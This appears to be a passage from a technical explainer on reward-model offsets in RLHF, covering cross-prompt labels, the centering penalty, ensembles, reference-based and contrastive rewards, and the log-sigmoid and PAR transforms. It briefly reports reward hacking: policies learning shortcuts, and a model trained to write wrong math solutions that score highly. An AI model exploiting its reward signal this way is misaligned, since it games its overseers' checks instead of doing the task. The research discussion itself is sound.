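Errors also accumulate along a path. If each link has a standard error of 0.3 logits, the difference in level between two prompts 100 links apart has a standard error of about 3 logits. Comparing every prompt with one common response would keep all prompts within two links of each other and limit the error to about 0.4 logits. The 2022 difference-scaling paper ties each picture to the next k pictures in a ring, which takes N × k connections for N pictures, compared with N(N − 1)/2 for connecting every pair. With 10,000 prompts and k = 3, a ring would need 30,000 connections instead of about 50 million, but prompts on opposite sides would be almost 1,700 links apart.

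The image dataset TID2013 shows that a large dataset can lack a common scale. It contains more than 400,000 comparisons among 3,000 distorted versions of 25 pictures, but observers compared only versions of the same picture. Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2018), in *Psychometric scaling of TID2013 dataset*, therefore collected 15,000 more judgments, mostly between different pictures or with undistorted originals. After the first 12,000, versions of some pictures still ranked consistently above or below the rest, which the researchers attribute partly to having too few comparisons linking different pictures. With the last 3,000 added, the pictures were more evenly mixed in the ranking. Some of the differences between pictures may have been real, since distortions are more noticeable on faces, for example.

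A reward model can work with fewer links than this because it estimates rewards from features that many prompts share. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that it has to, because preference data contain so few comparisons. A public leaderboard they cite ranks 130 language models from 1.7 million comparisons, while a typical preference dataset compares each response only once. Such a dataset has N/2 comparisons for N responses, but estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes on the order of N log N. Shared features can spread the information from a few thousand links to other prompts, but they can't replace links that the data lack altogether.

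### A simulated test of cross-prompt labels

Sun and colleagues tested whether cross-prompt comparisons train better reward models. They used about 42,000 training prompts from each of two public datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, and generated responses with six language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. An existing "golden" reward model simulated the annotators, picking the response it scored higher with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference between the scores and β, usually 1, sets how reliable the simulated annotator is.

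In the ordinary setup, each of 40,000 labeled pairs held two responses to the same prompt. In the cross-prompt setup, the team drew the two responses in each pair at random from the whole dataset. The reward models were small networks or decision trees that took a numerical representation of the prompt and response as input. To test them, the team generated 500 responses to each of about 2,300 new prompts, let the reward model pick one, and measured how far the chosen response's golden score exceeded the language model's usual score.

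Reward models trained on cross-prompt labels picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt labels. Sun and colleagues show the gains in charts without giving exact numbers, and the gains depended heavily on how different the two responses to a prompt were. Cross-prompt training helped a lot when the team paired the two middle-ranked of ten responses, a setting where same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model. Most of the advantage disappeared when the team paired the best response with the worst. Random same-prompt pairs had average score gaps close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, so the team expects ordinary datasets to benefit from cross-prompt labels.

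They attribute this to label accuracy. Annotators make fewer mistakes when two responses differ more in quality, and responses to different prompts usually differ more because average response quality also varies between prompts. In the running example, annotators choose the better response 73% of the time within a prompt and 94% of the time, on average, across the two prompts.

Cross-prompt comparisons improve label accuracy more when quality varies more between prompts. If the quality of responses to one prompt is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one logit, same-prompt labels are right about 73% of the time. (The paper prints 67.5%, but that figure corresponds to half the variance in its own formula.) Cross-prompt labels are right 78% of the time if half of all variation in quality is between prompts, and 75% of the time if a quarter is. If none is, they are no more accurate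 than same-prompt labels.

A reward model supplied the simulation's labels. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts account for a larger share of the variation in released reward models' scores than in human ratings, so the simulation may overstate the gain with human annotators.

The golden model also had a cross-prompt scale before anyone used it to compare prompts. Its labels carry over any offsets in that scale, as threshold labels taken from other models do.

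More accurate labels aren't always more informative either. A label that is nearly always right shows which response is better but gives little information about how much better it is. In another part of their theory, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses with fairly similar rewards, because estimates of the reward gap become unstable when one response almost always wins.

### What the correct level is worth

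Choosing the best of 500 responses to one prompt doesn't depend on the offsets, so this test can't show whether cross-prompt training got them right. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski came closer to testing this, though with ratings instead of comparisons. They split the squared error for a prompt's four responses into the error in the differences between responses and the error in the prompt's average score. They trained three versions of the same network on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. One learned each prompt's correct average rating, another learned averages shuffled between prompts, and the third learned only the differences.

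Each version then selected the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version with correct averages selected responses that people had rated 0.118 points higher, on the scale from 0 to 4, than the differences-only version's selections and 0.111 points higher than the shuffled version's. But the differences-only version ranked two responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), so a developer who looked only at that accuracy would have picked the wrong model for filtering data.

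Cross-prompt comparisons could determine these averages up to a single constant, and selecting a top 30% doesn't require knowing that constant. Nobody seems to have repeated Sun and colleagues' experiment with human annotators or tested cross-prompt comparisons for this kind of selection.

### Can people compare answers to different questions?

If an annotator has to choose between a limerick and an explanation of a tax rule, "better" could mean more useful, more skillful or more important, so the guidelines have to define it. The natural definition is that the better response comes closer to fully meeting its own request. Annotators who follow it in effect rate both responses in their heads.

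When an annotator compares responses to different prompts, their general strictness still cancels out, as it does within a prompt, but strictness that varies by topic doesn't. An annotator who is more lenient on medical answers will favor them over answers about history.

The human evidence comes from image and video research, where raters can be asked a much narrower question. In *The relation between MOS and pairwise comparisons*, 15 people compared compressed videos of different scenes and chose the better one "in terms of compression artifacts". They judged 80 pairs in about 20 minutes. These comparisons put the scenes on a common scale and made the scores more precise. Adding 90 same-scene pairs instead barely changed the scores, with a correlation of 0.997 between old and new.

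Researchers disagree about whether comparing different pictures is harder than comparing versions of the same one. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* cites earlier work that found the two about equally difficult. *Learning to Rank for Blind Image Quality Assessment* (2013) argues that comparing different pictures is much harder when their quality is similar, and asks observers to judge only the easy pairs. Easy pairs avoid mistakes but measure the distance between two levels poorly. Measuring that distance to a given precision takes about five times as many judgments when 95% of people prefer one answer as when they split evenly.

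Extra noise could cancel the gain in label accuracy. Suppose again that half of the variation in quality lies between prompts. If annotators are more than about 1.4 times as noisy when they compare across prompts, their cross-prompt labels are less accurate than their same-prompt labels. Even then, the cross-prompt labels would contain information about the offsets, which same-prompt labels lack.

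A project that already has ratings can produce cross-prompt pairs without new annotation. *Content-Diverse Comparisons improve IQA* (2022) trains an image-quality model on pairs of images with different content and takes the labels from existing human ratings. This makes fuller use of the ratings but adds no new information, so a generous rater's inflated scores also bias the comparisons.

### Learning "chosen" and "rejected" separately

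Sun and colleagues also propose training on single responses instead of pairs. Their classification reward model learns to predict whether annotators chose or rejected a response, and the reward is the log-odds of "chosen". An ordinary classifier can do this, with a loss like the one for safe/unsafe labels. Unlike a safety label, though, a chosen/rejected label depends on which other response the annotator compared it with.

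With unlimited data, the score is the log-odds that the response beats an opponent drawn from the ones it meets. The running example shows how much depends on the draw:

| Response | Deserved rating | Opponent from the same prompt | Opponent from either prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 1 | 2.1 |
| A2 | 3 | −1 | 0.9 |
| B1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B2 | 0 | −1 | −2.1 |

When responses are compared only with others from the same prompt, A2 is always paired with A1, so annotators reject it 73% of the time. It gets the same score as the useless B2 and a lower score than the poor B1. If annotators always agreed with the deserved ratings, they would reject A2 every time, and its label would not distinguish it from a useless answer.

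The classification loss determines each score uniquely. But when a prompt has two responses, one wins exactly when the other loses, so their scores sum to zero. The loss therefore fixes each prompt's offset by convention, making the prompt's average score zero. It also doubles the scale, so a true gap of one logit becomes a gap of two.

When each response meets opponents from both prompts, the order is right. The distances are slightly off, at 1.2, 1.7 and 1.2 instead of 1, 2 and 1. Zero now marks a response that would win half of its comparisons, so adding stronger responses to the pool would lower every score. Sun and colleagues prove that if the Bradley–Terry model holds,

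s(y) ≥ r(y) − log E[ exp( r(y′) ) ],

where s is the classification score, r the true reward and y′ a random opponent. They call the last term a constant. It is one only if all responses face the same pool of opponents. In same-prompt data the pool changes with the prompt, so the term acts as a prompt offset.

In their simulations, classification usually led to better picks from the 500 responses than the Bradley–Terry loss did, with 5,000 to 40,000 labeled pairs. Its picks also worsened less when more labels were wrong, though the Bradley–Terry loss did better when fewer than 10% were wrong. Every pick was again among responses to one prompt, so the false zero couldn't make the picks worse.

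Image researchers had the same problem when they scored pictures by counting wins. An image's published score in TID2013 is its number of wins in nine comparisons. After the opening rounds, the tournament matched images with similar records, so good images met good opponents and lost more often than they would have against random ones. Mikhailiuk and colleagues picked 300 pairs on which win counts and fitted scores disagreed most, and asked new observers to compare them. Gaps between fitted scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the observers' choices, against 0.52 for win counts. In the video study, fitted scores correlated with human ratings at 0.93 and win counts at 0.80.

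A label for a single response avoids this problem if it doesn't depend on another response. *WildReward* (2026) labels responses by users' reactions in real conversations, using four levels from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and trains the model to predict the level. In principle, this makes scores comparable across prompts, but it didn't improve selection in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test on HelpSteer. The top 30% of responses by WildReward's score averaged 3.24 for helpfulness, while those chosen by six other released reward models, three of them trained on comparisons, averaged 3.20 to 3.33. User satisfaction and annotators' helpfulness ratings are different standards, which may explain part of the result.

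## The centering penalty

The centering penalty is an extra term in the training loss that pulls the two rewards in each labeled pair toward a sum of zero. Unlike ratings, threshold labels and comparisons across prompts, it requires no new annotation. It gives every prompt's scores the same reference point, but it adds no information about how good the responses are.

### Why an ensemble needs a shared zero

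Eisenstein and colleagues proposed the penalty to combine several reward models into an ensemble. If one model wrongly gives a bad response a high score, the others may not, so a cautious rule such as taking the minimum or median score can filter out the error. But these rules compare scores across models, which is meaningless if each model has its own prompt offset.

In the table, three reward models score A1 and A2. The first two correctly put A1 one point higher, and the third wrongly prefers A2. The right-hand columns show the same models after adding an offset of 5 to the first model's scores and −5 to the second's, which changes none of the predicted preferences.

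| | A1, centered | A2, centered | A1, with offsets | A2, with offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −4.5 | −5.5 |
| Model 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| Median | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | −0.5 | −0.5 | −4.5 | −5.5 |

With offsets, the median always comes from model 3, because its scores lie between those of the other two models. The ensemble therefore has the same error as model 3. The minimum always comes from model 2. Only the mean ranks the responses the same way with and without offsets, because offsets shift the mean score of every response to a prompt equally.

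Let r⁺ be the reward of the preferred response and r⁻ the reward of the rejected one. The penalized loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + η(r⁺ + r⁻)²,

where η is a small positive number. (The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign in an objective that training maximizes, which would favor large sums. It has to be a minus sign there.)

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The versions at each size differed only in their random seed. For each of two tasks, they fine-tuned every version five times with η = 0.01. One task used preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and the other used preferences between an assistant's answers. A third task needed no penalty because it used labels on single responses, which already fix the offsets.

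The 25 largest summary models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs agreed on the best of 16 summaries only about 40% of the time. An ensemble is meant to exploit disagreements like these.

The next table shows how well ensembles of five models from different pretraining runs picked the best of 64 summaries or 32 answers. The win rate is how often a larger reward model scored the chosen response above one from the starting language model.

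| How the ensemble combines scores | Summaries | Assistant answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Single model, on average | 85.3% | 77.9% |

The mean, which doesn't need a shared zero, did best, though with the smallest models the minimum (72.7%) and the mean minus the standard deviation (73.1%) were slightly ahead of it (72.1%) on summaries. Every ensemble that learned from comparisons used the penalty, so the results show that ensembles help but not how much the penalty contributes.

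A shared zero also can't correct an error that every reward model makes. The models all gave lists high scores, so after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% of the responses in the preference data.

### What happens to a single pair

Let m be the midpoint of the two rewards and d the gap between them. The sum of the rewards is 2m, so the loss becomes

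L = −log σ(d) + 4ηm².

The first term depends only on the gap, and the second only on the midpoint. If each prompt has one pair and the rewards can vary independently, then for any η above 0 the loss is lowest when the midpoint is zero and the gap is the same as it would be without the penalty. The penalty therefore determines each prompt's offset without worsening the fit to the comparisons.

In the running example, the two responses to each of prompts A and B get rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, as in reward model 1 from the first section. The penalty doesn't depend on quality, so it can't favor the deserved ratings. All four sets of scores below predict the same preferences, so only the penalty distinguishes them.

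| Scores for A1, A2, B1, B2 | Sum for prompt A | Sum for prompt B | Average penalty at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved ratings: 4, 3, 1, 0 | 7 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Deserved ratings minus 2: 2, 1, −1, −2 | 3 | −3 | 0.09 |
| Reward model 1: 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward model 2: −1, −2, 6, 5 | −3 | 11 | 0.65 |

The absolute scores in the second row are valid and average zero, but they still incur a penalty. Any score difference between prompts raises the penalty, whether or not it reflects a real difference in quality.

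After centering, a filter that keeps responses with positive scores keeps A1 and B1, the winner of each pair. It rejects A2, which deserves a 3, even though B1 deserves only a 1. Training a classifier on "chosen" and "rejected" labels from the same pairs also gives a zero that doesn't separate good responses from bad ones.

The penalty is also weak once the midpoint is close to zero. Its slope with respect to each reward is 2η(r⁺ + r⁻), so it moves both rewards in the same direction. At η = 0.01, reward model 2's scores for prompt B give a slope of 0.22, while a pair whose rewards sum to 1 gives 0.02. The slope of the pairwise loss at a gap of one logit is 0.27, more than ten times the slope for that second pair. Small offsets may therefore remain after training, especially since all prompts share the network's weights.

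### When a response appears in more than one pair

When pairs overlap, the penalty can't always reach zero without changing the reward differences. Suppose annotators compare three responses to one prompt and find P one logit better than Q, and Q one logit better than R. The rewards in each pair sum to zero only if P and R both have the negative of Q's reward, which makes P and R equal. But P should score two logits higher than R.

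The best compromise gives Q a reward of 0, P a reward of d and R a reward of −d. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives

σ(d) + 2ηd = 0.73,

where 0.73 is the share of annotators who prefer the better response in each pair. Without the penalty, d would be 1. At η = 0.001 it is 0.99, at η = 0.01 it is 0.91, and at η = 0.1 it is 0.52. The order is still correct, but the gaps no longer equal the log-odds of a preference.

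Something similar can happen when every prompt has only two responses, because the network scores each response without seeing the other. It can't reliably arrange for the two scores to cancel. If it scores two independently drawn responses to a prompt, and the rewards for that prompt have an average of zero and a variance of v, then

E[(r₁ + r₂)²] = 2v = E[(r₁ − r₂)²].

On average, the penalty on the sum is then as large as a penalty on the gap would be. The network can lower it by giving scores that are closer together. If the quality of responses to one prompt has a standard deviation of one logit, η = 0.01 shrinks the best-fitting gaps by about 15% and η = 0.001 by about 2%. A network that generalizes to new responses can't avoid this shrinkage, though one that memorizes its training pairs can.

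The zero also depends on which responses are in the pairs. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the average reward for a single sampled response was between 0.59 and 0.79, depending on the task and the size of the reward model. One likely reason is that the language models writing these responses had been fine-tuned on good examples, so their responses were better than the average labeled one. Reinforcement learning moves responses further from the training pairs, and the penalty doesn't keep the reward models' zeros aligned on those responses.

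### Penalties that also limit the unit

With one label per pair, the pairwise loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The centering penalty doesn't stop this, since two rewards that sum to zero still do so after being multiplied by 10. An ℓ2 penalty, which adds up the squared rewards, does. The identity

(r⁺)² + (r⁻)² = ½[ (r⁺ + r⁻)² + (r⁺ − r⁻)² ]

shows that it is half a centering penalty plus half a penalty on the gap. It sets the midpoint to zero and limits the gap as well.

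A range penalty keeps scores inside fixed limits. InternLM2, an open language model released in 2024, came with a reward model whose loss included a logarithmic barrier,

−log(5 + r) − log(5 − r),

which is lowest at a reward of 0 and rises to infinity as the reward approaches 5 or −5. Close to zero the barrier behaves like a weak ℓ2 penalty. For a single pair it also sets the midpoint to zero, because at any given gap the barrier is lowest when the two rewards are equally far from zero.

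The table compares the effects on one pair, with the plain Bradley–Terry loss in every row. The third column uses a single label, which marks A1 as better. The last column uses the true share of 73% as a soft label.

| Penalty | Weight | Gap with one label | Gap with a 73% soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | no limit | 1 |
| Centering | 0.01 | no limit | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 0.01 | 3.4 | 0.95 |
| ℓ2 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.68 |
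| Barrier at −5 and 5 | 0.02 | 5.2 | 1.00 |

All of these limits are conventions. A developer who raises the ℓ2 weight from 0.01 to 0.1 halves the score gap for a single label without learning anything about A1 or A2. Scores of a predictable size are still convenient, because the right strength for the penalty on moving away from the starting model depends on the unit of reward. Predictable scores don't protect against reward hacking, and an ℓ2-regularized reward model can still fail under PPO. A barrier also compresses differences near its limits, as a rating scale does near its ceiling.

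The model by Afsharrad and colleagues learns thresholds for preference strength. If the network fits every training pair, the rewards and thresholds can grow together without limit. If it gets some pairs wrong, the loss on those pairs rises in proportion to the scale of the rewards and thresholds, which can stop the growth.

In real training on HelpSteer3 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and no penalty, the thresholds rose throughout, and the rewards of preferred and rejected responses moved steadily apart. A penalty on the squared thresholds, with a weight of 0.1 or 1, stopped both trends. Rewards on the training data then settled at roughly 0 to 2 for preferred responses and −2 to −4 for rejected ones.

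The team penalized only the thresholds, but this also limited the rewards because the loss links the two. The midpoint was around −1 instead of 0 because this loss does not control the sum of the rewards. A threshold penalty and a centering penalty therefore constrain different quantities, and a developer could use both.

### The option in TRL and how projects use it

Many developers encounter the centering penalty as a setting in TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), an open-source library for training language models. *Reward Modeling*, a page of Hugging Face's documentation for the library, calls the setting `center_rewards_coefficient`. It is off by default, and the recommended value is 0.01, as in the original experiments. For reference results, the page points to the discussion of the code change that added the setting.

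The documentation presents the penalty as a way to make rewards average zero, which developers often do by subtracting a model's average score from each of its scores. Subtracting the average keeps the differences between prompts, while the centering penalty removes them, whether they are true or false. For example, subtracting the average of 2 from the deserved ratings gives 2, 1, −1 and −2, which still shows that prompt A has the better responses. Subtracting 2 from reward model 2's scores gives −3, −4, 4 and 3, which keeps its false offsets. A developer who only wants scores of a convenient size should subtract the average, since this can't make an anchored model worse.

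*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) confuses the penalty with subtracting the average reward that the current language model's responses get for the same prompt. It calls this subtraction reward centering and states that TRL implements it through the coefficient. That average changes during reinforcement learning. If the language model writes A1 73% of the time and A2 otherwise, the deserved ratings average 3.73, so A1 gets 0.27 and A2 gets −0.73. The TRL option applies earlier, while the reward model is learning from labeled pairs, and pushes their scores toward 0.5 and −0.5 regardless of what the language model later writes.

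*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) uses a centering penalty with a weight of 0.001, together with label smoothing, which treats each label as 95% certain. The penalty sets the midpoint of each pair's scores to zero, and smoothing limits the gap between them to log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. With a single label per pair, the best scores are therefore about 1.5 and −1.5 for every pair. The developers chose the 5% uncertainty, so this unit is a convention too.

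The same project then trains a language model to maximize the average reward while keeping its divergence from the starting model below a fixed limit. As in ordinary RLHF, adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change which language model is best. Under a fixed limit, changing the unit of reward doesn't either. The centering penalty can therefore make training more stable, but it can't change which model is best.

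The zero does matter if later steps treat positive and negative rewards differently. *BaseReward* (2025), which develops a reward model for text and images, tested two common ways to regularize training. One was the centering penalty, with weights from 0 to 0.1. The other, length normalization, divided each reward by the logarithm of the response's length to keep the model from favoring long responses. The paper reports no gain from length normalization alone, and its default setup uses no regularization.

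Dividing a reward by the logarithm of the response's length penalizes longer responses when the reward is positive and favors them when it is negative. The logarithm is about 4 for a response of 55 tokens and about 8 for one of 3,000. If both have a raw reward of 4, their scores become 1 and 0.5, so the longer one scores lower. If both have a raw reward of −4, their scores become −1 and −0.5, so the longer one scores higher. Without an anchor, the direction of the effect depends on a prompt offset. With centering, the method tends to penalize length in winning responses and favor it in losing ones, which a developer is unlikely to want.

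Some methods remove the offset from a calculation instead of from the reward model. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores every partial version of a response, from its first token onward, and uses σ to convert the scores to values between 0 and 1. Raw rewards are often so far from zero that σ returns almost exactly 0 or 1, so the method first subtracts the average reward of the other response's partial versions. This subtraction cancels any prompt offset in the calculation, but the finished model's scores can still contain one.

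### Does centering separate good responses from bad ones?

Di, Han and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for the penalty in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, using a loss they call Center-Regularized Bradley–Terry. It includes the same penalty, which they describe as an L2 term. They write that the penalty improves the separation between high- and low-quality responses, and point to a chart in which the scores of preferred and rejected solutions barely overlap. The model ranked 98.89% of 14,181 pairs correctly.

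The chart doesn't show whether the penalty helped, because the paper includes no reward model trained on the same pairs without it. The paper also doesn't give the penalty's weight. In a separate test on MATH-500 problems, the trained model identified the correct solution in 81.4% of pairs, compared with 48.5% for the language model it started from and 72.7% for GPT-4.1. Training on the pairs therefore worked, but plain Bradley–Terry training might have done equally well.

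Centering can also make such a chart look better without improving any judgment. Under reward model 2, the preferred responses A1 and B1 score −1 and 6, and the rejected responses score −2 and 5, so the two groups overlap. After centering, both preferred responses score 0.5 and both rejected ones score −0.5, which separates the groups perfectly even though the gaps within each prompt are unchanged. The deserved ratings of the two groups overlap, because the rejected A2 is much better than the preferred B1, so the centered scores separate the groups more neatly than the actual quality of the responses does.

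However, Di and colleagues' data suit centering better than ordinary preference data do. Every pair contains one correct and one incorrect solution, so "preferred" always means "correct". With zero halfway between the two rewards, a positive score therefore suggests a correct solution for any problem. This information comes from how the team built the pairs, not from the penalty. Training on single solutions labeled correct or incorrect would provide the same zero more directly.

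A stable zero also has a practical use. The team limits each score to the range from −3.5 to 3.5, rounds it to the nearest of 11 levels, and uses it as part of the reward for another model. Suppose a correct and an incorrect solution to a problem score 3 and −3. If an offset added 6 to both scores, they would become 9 and 3, which the limits and rounding would turn into 3.5 and 3, shrinking the gap from 6 points to half a point. The penalty probably prevents much of this, though the team didn't test it.

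Even this zero stops separating correct solutions from wrong ones when a language model learns to exploit it. To get convincing mistakes as training data, Di and colleagues rewarded a model for writing solutions that had wrong answers but scored highly on their reward model. In one example, a convincing wrong solution scored 3.34, a correct one 3.21 and an ordinary wrong one −3.13. Most of the convincing mistakes had positive scores, so a filter with a threshold of zero would have let them through.

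## Scoring against demonstrations and reference responses

The centering penalty places zero halfway between the two responses in each labeled pair. Developers can instead pick particular responses after training the reward model and subtract their scores, so that zero means "as good as these". This needs no new labels. Subtracting the average score of the chosen responses from every score fixes only the global constant, while subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt removes the prompt offset.

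### One shift for every prompt

Two early OpenAI projects shifted all of a reward model's scores by a single constant. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) chose the constant so that the human-written summaries in their dataset had an average score of zero. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did the same for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using demonstrations written by their labelers.

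Suppose A1 and B1 in the running example are demonstrations written by people. Reward model 2 scores them −1 and 6, an average of 2.5. Subtracting that average from every score gives −3.5 for A1, −4.5 for A2, 3.5 for B1 and 2.5 for B2. The demonstrations now average zero, but the useless B2 still scores six points above the excellent A1. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that a response is better than a typical demonstration.

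The shift is still convenient for training. Both projects used PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward a response will receive. If rewards start near zero, the critic has less to learn at first.

### A reference for each prompt

Let y_ref be a chosen response to prompt x. Subtracting its reward cancels the prompt offset:

[ r(x, y) + C(x) ] − [ r(x, y_ref) + C(x) ] = r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref).

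Comparisons determine the difference between the scores of y and the reference response, because this difference equals the log-odds that annotators prefer y. A difference of 0 means annotators are evenly split between the two.

With the second response to each prompt as the reference, A1 and B1 now both score +1, whether the rewards come from the deserved ratings, reward model 1 or reward model 2. But the references deserve ratings of 3 and 0, so +1 describes an excellent response to prompt A and a poor one to prompt B. As with centered scores, a filter for positive scores would keep B1 and reject A2. A score of zero means that a response matches its reference, so zero represents the same quality across prompts only if the references are equally good.

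Subtracting the reference's score also passes its error on to every other score for the prompt. If a reward model overrates the reference by a point, every other response to that prompt scores a point lower than it should.

### Contrastive rewards

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the language model's own responses as references. Before reinforcement learning began, they sampled up to five per prompt, scored them with the reward model and stored the average. During PPO, they subtracted that average from the reward model's score for each new response to the prompt.

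They found that PPO's usual practice of dividing rewards by their running standard deviation slowed learning, so they dropped it. They then multiplied the difference by a factor

λ = (running average of the raw rewards) / (running average of the differences),

which is meant to restore the original scale. As written, this formula brings the global constant back in. If the raw rewards average 2 and the differences average 0.5, λ is 4. Adding 2 to every raw reward leaves all the differences alone but doubles λ to 8. Subtracting 3 instead makes λ equal to −2, and training would then favor the worse responses. The formula is also unstable at the start, when the policy (the language model in training) is still identical to the starting model and the differences average about zero.

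Shen and colleagues tested the method with Llama 7B. GPT-4 compared pairs of responses, and three people decided the cases where its verdict was a tie or changed with the order of the responses. The contrastive version's win rate against ordinary PPO exceeded its loss rate by 17.7 percentage points on harmlessness and 28.0 on summarization. For helpfulness, the margin is 23.0 in one table and 18.5 in another. With 100 prompts per task, each margin has a standard error of roughly 7 to 9 points.

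Two public reward models, used as further judges, gave different estimates of the gain. On the HH-RLHF dialogues, one scored the contrastive version higher 77.2% of the time and the other only 54.4%. A version built on Mistral 7B scored 6.90 on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, against 6.88 for PPO, but it produced harmful answers in fewer of the attempts to elicit them (4.3% against 11.6%).

More references generally increased the margin over PPO. With one, three and five references, the margin was 2.9, 14.7 and 18.5 points on helpfulness, and 3.0, 15.0 and 28.0 on summarization. On harmlessness it was 15.7, 11.7 and 17.7, with no clear trend.

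The team also reports that the method helps most on difficult prompts, meaning those where the starting model's responses received low average rewards. But average reward depends on the prompt offsets that the method is supposed to remove, so some of the "difficult" prompts may simply have low offsets.

Their theoretical argument is weaker than the experiments. They consider a reward model that outputs 0 or 1, with probability c₀ of accepting a bad response and c₁ of rejecting a good one, and state that the average contrastive reward is

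(1 − c₀ − c₁) × Pr( r ≠ r_base ) × ( 2 Pr(good) − 1 ),

where r_base is the reference's reward. They conclude that subtraction automatically gives less weight to prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. The formula doesn't follow from the stated assumption, which is that the two rewards are independent given the response's true quality. Suppose the reward model is perfect, and the response and the reference are each good 90% of the time, independently. The average difference is then zero, while the formula gives 1 × 0.18 × 0.8, or 0.14. The first factor also has nothing to do with references, since a raw reward of this kind separates good from bad responses by 1 − c₀ − c₁ on average.

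### The log-sigmoid transform

Subtracting a reference response's score from the reward doesn't change the optimal language model, for the same reason that prompt offsets don't. This no longer holds if a developer applies a non-linear function to the reward, because the result then depends on where each prompt's scores lie on the function's curve.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive such a function from a definition of success. They call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to the reference, which happens with probability σ(r − r_ref) under the Bradley–Terry model. They want the trained model to write responses as the starting model would, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, this target is

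π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) ),

where π_ref is the starting model. RLHF with a divergence penalty of weight β leads to π_ref exp(u/β), where u is the reward used in training. The two match at β = 1 if

u = log σ( r − r_ref ).

Other values of β raise the probability of being good to the power 1/β, which makes the preference for good responses stronger or weaker.

The transformed reward u rises almost one for one with the raw reward far below the reference and levels off far above it. In the team's example, two responses beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Training on raw rewards multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by 10, while training on u multiplies them by only 1.01. If the reference is already good, a person would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and a reward model probably can't detect that difference reliably.

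The next table shows why the transform needs a reference. It gives how often the optimal model writes the better of two responses if β is 1 and the starting model writes both equally often.

| Reward used in training | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| r, from any of the three sets of scores | 73% | 73% |
| log σ(r), deserved ratings | 51% | 59% |
| log σ(r), reward model 1 | 62% | 62% |
| log σ(r), reward model 2 | 69% | 50% |
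| log σ(r − r_ref), from any of the three | 59% | 59% |

Without a reference, three sets of scores that fit the comparisons equally well produce three different language models. Under reward model 2, both responses to prompt B score so high that the curve is flat there, and training would barely distinguish them. Wang and colleagues cite this as one reason a fixed cutoff such as zero isn't meaningful.

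The transform can also combine several goals. If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, the sum of the two transformed rewards is the log probability that the response is good in both respects. Suppose one response beats each reference 90% of the time, and another beats the helpfulness reference 45% of the time and the harmlessness reference 99% of the time. Their raw log-odds have the same sum, but the first response is 1.8 times as likely to be good in both respects (81% versus 45%), so the transform favors it.

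For harmlessness, the team used variations of "I can't answer that" as references. For helpfulness, it sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and aimed for the 85th percentile of their rewards. To avoid sampling responses for every new prompt, it trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the rewards from the prompt, then calculated the percentile by assuming a normal distribution. Any error in the predicted mean adds a new offset for that prompt.

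In tests with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, training on the transformed reward beat training on the raw reward at every distance from the starting model, when scored by either a larger reward model or a larger PaLM 2. Models trained on the transformed reward also used fewer shortcuts, such as writing lists or telling the user to see a professional.

The researchers then tested each half of the transform separately on helpfulness. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid performed no differently from the raw reward. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than the raw reward. So in this experiment, the reference helped only because it positioned the log-sigmoid correctly for each prompt.

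### PAR: the probability of beating the reference

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

r_RL = σ( r − r_ref ),

averaged over M references. This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that an annotator would prefer the response to the reference. It always lies between 0 and 1 and changes fastest when the two are equally good. The references come from the starting model, so training begins on the steepest part of the curve.

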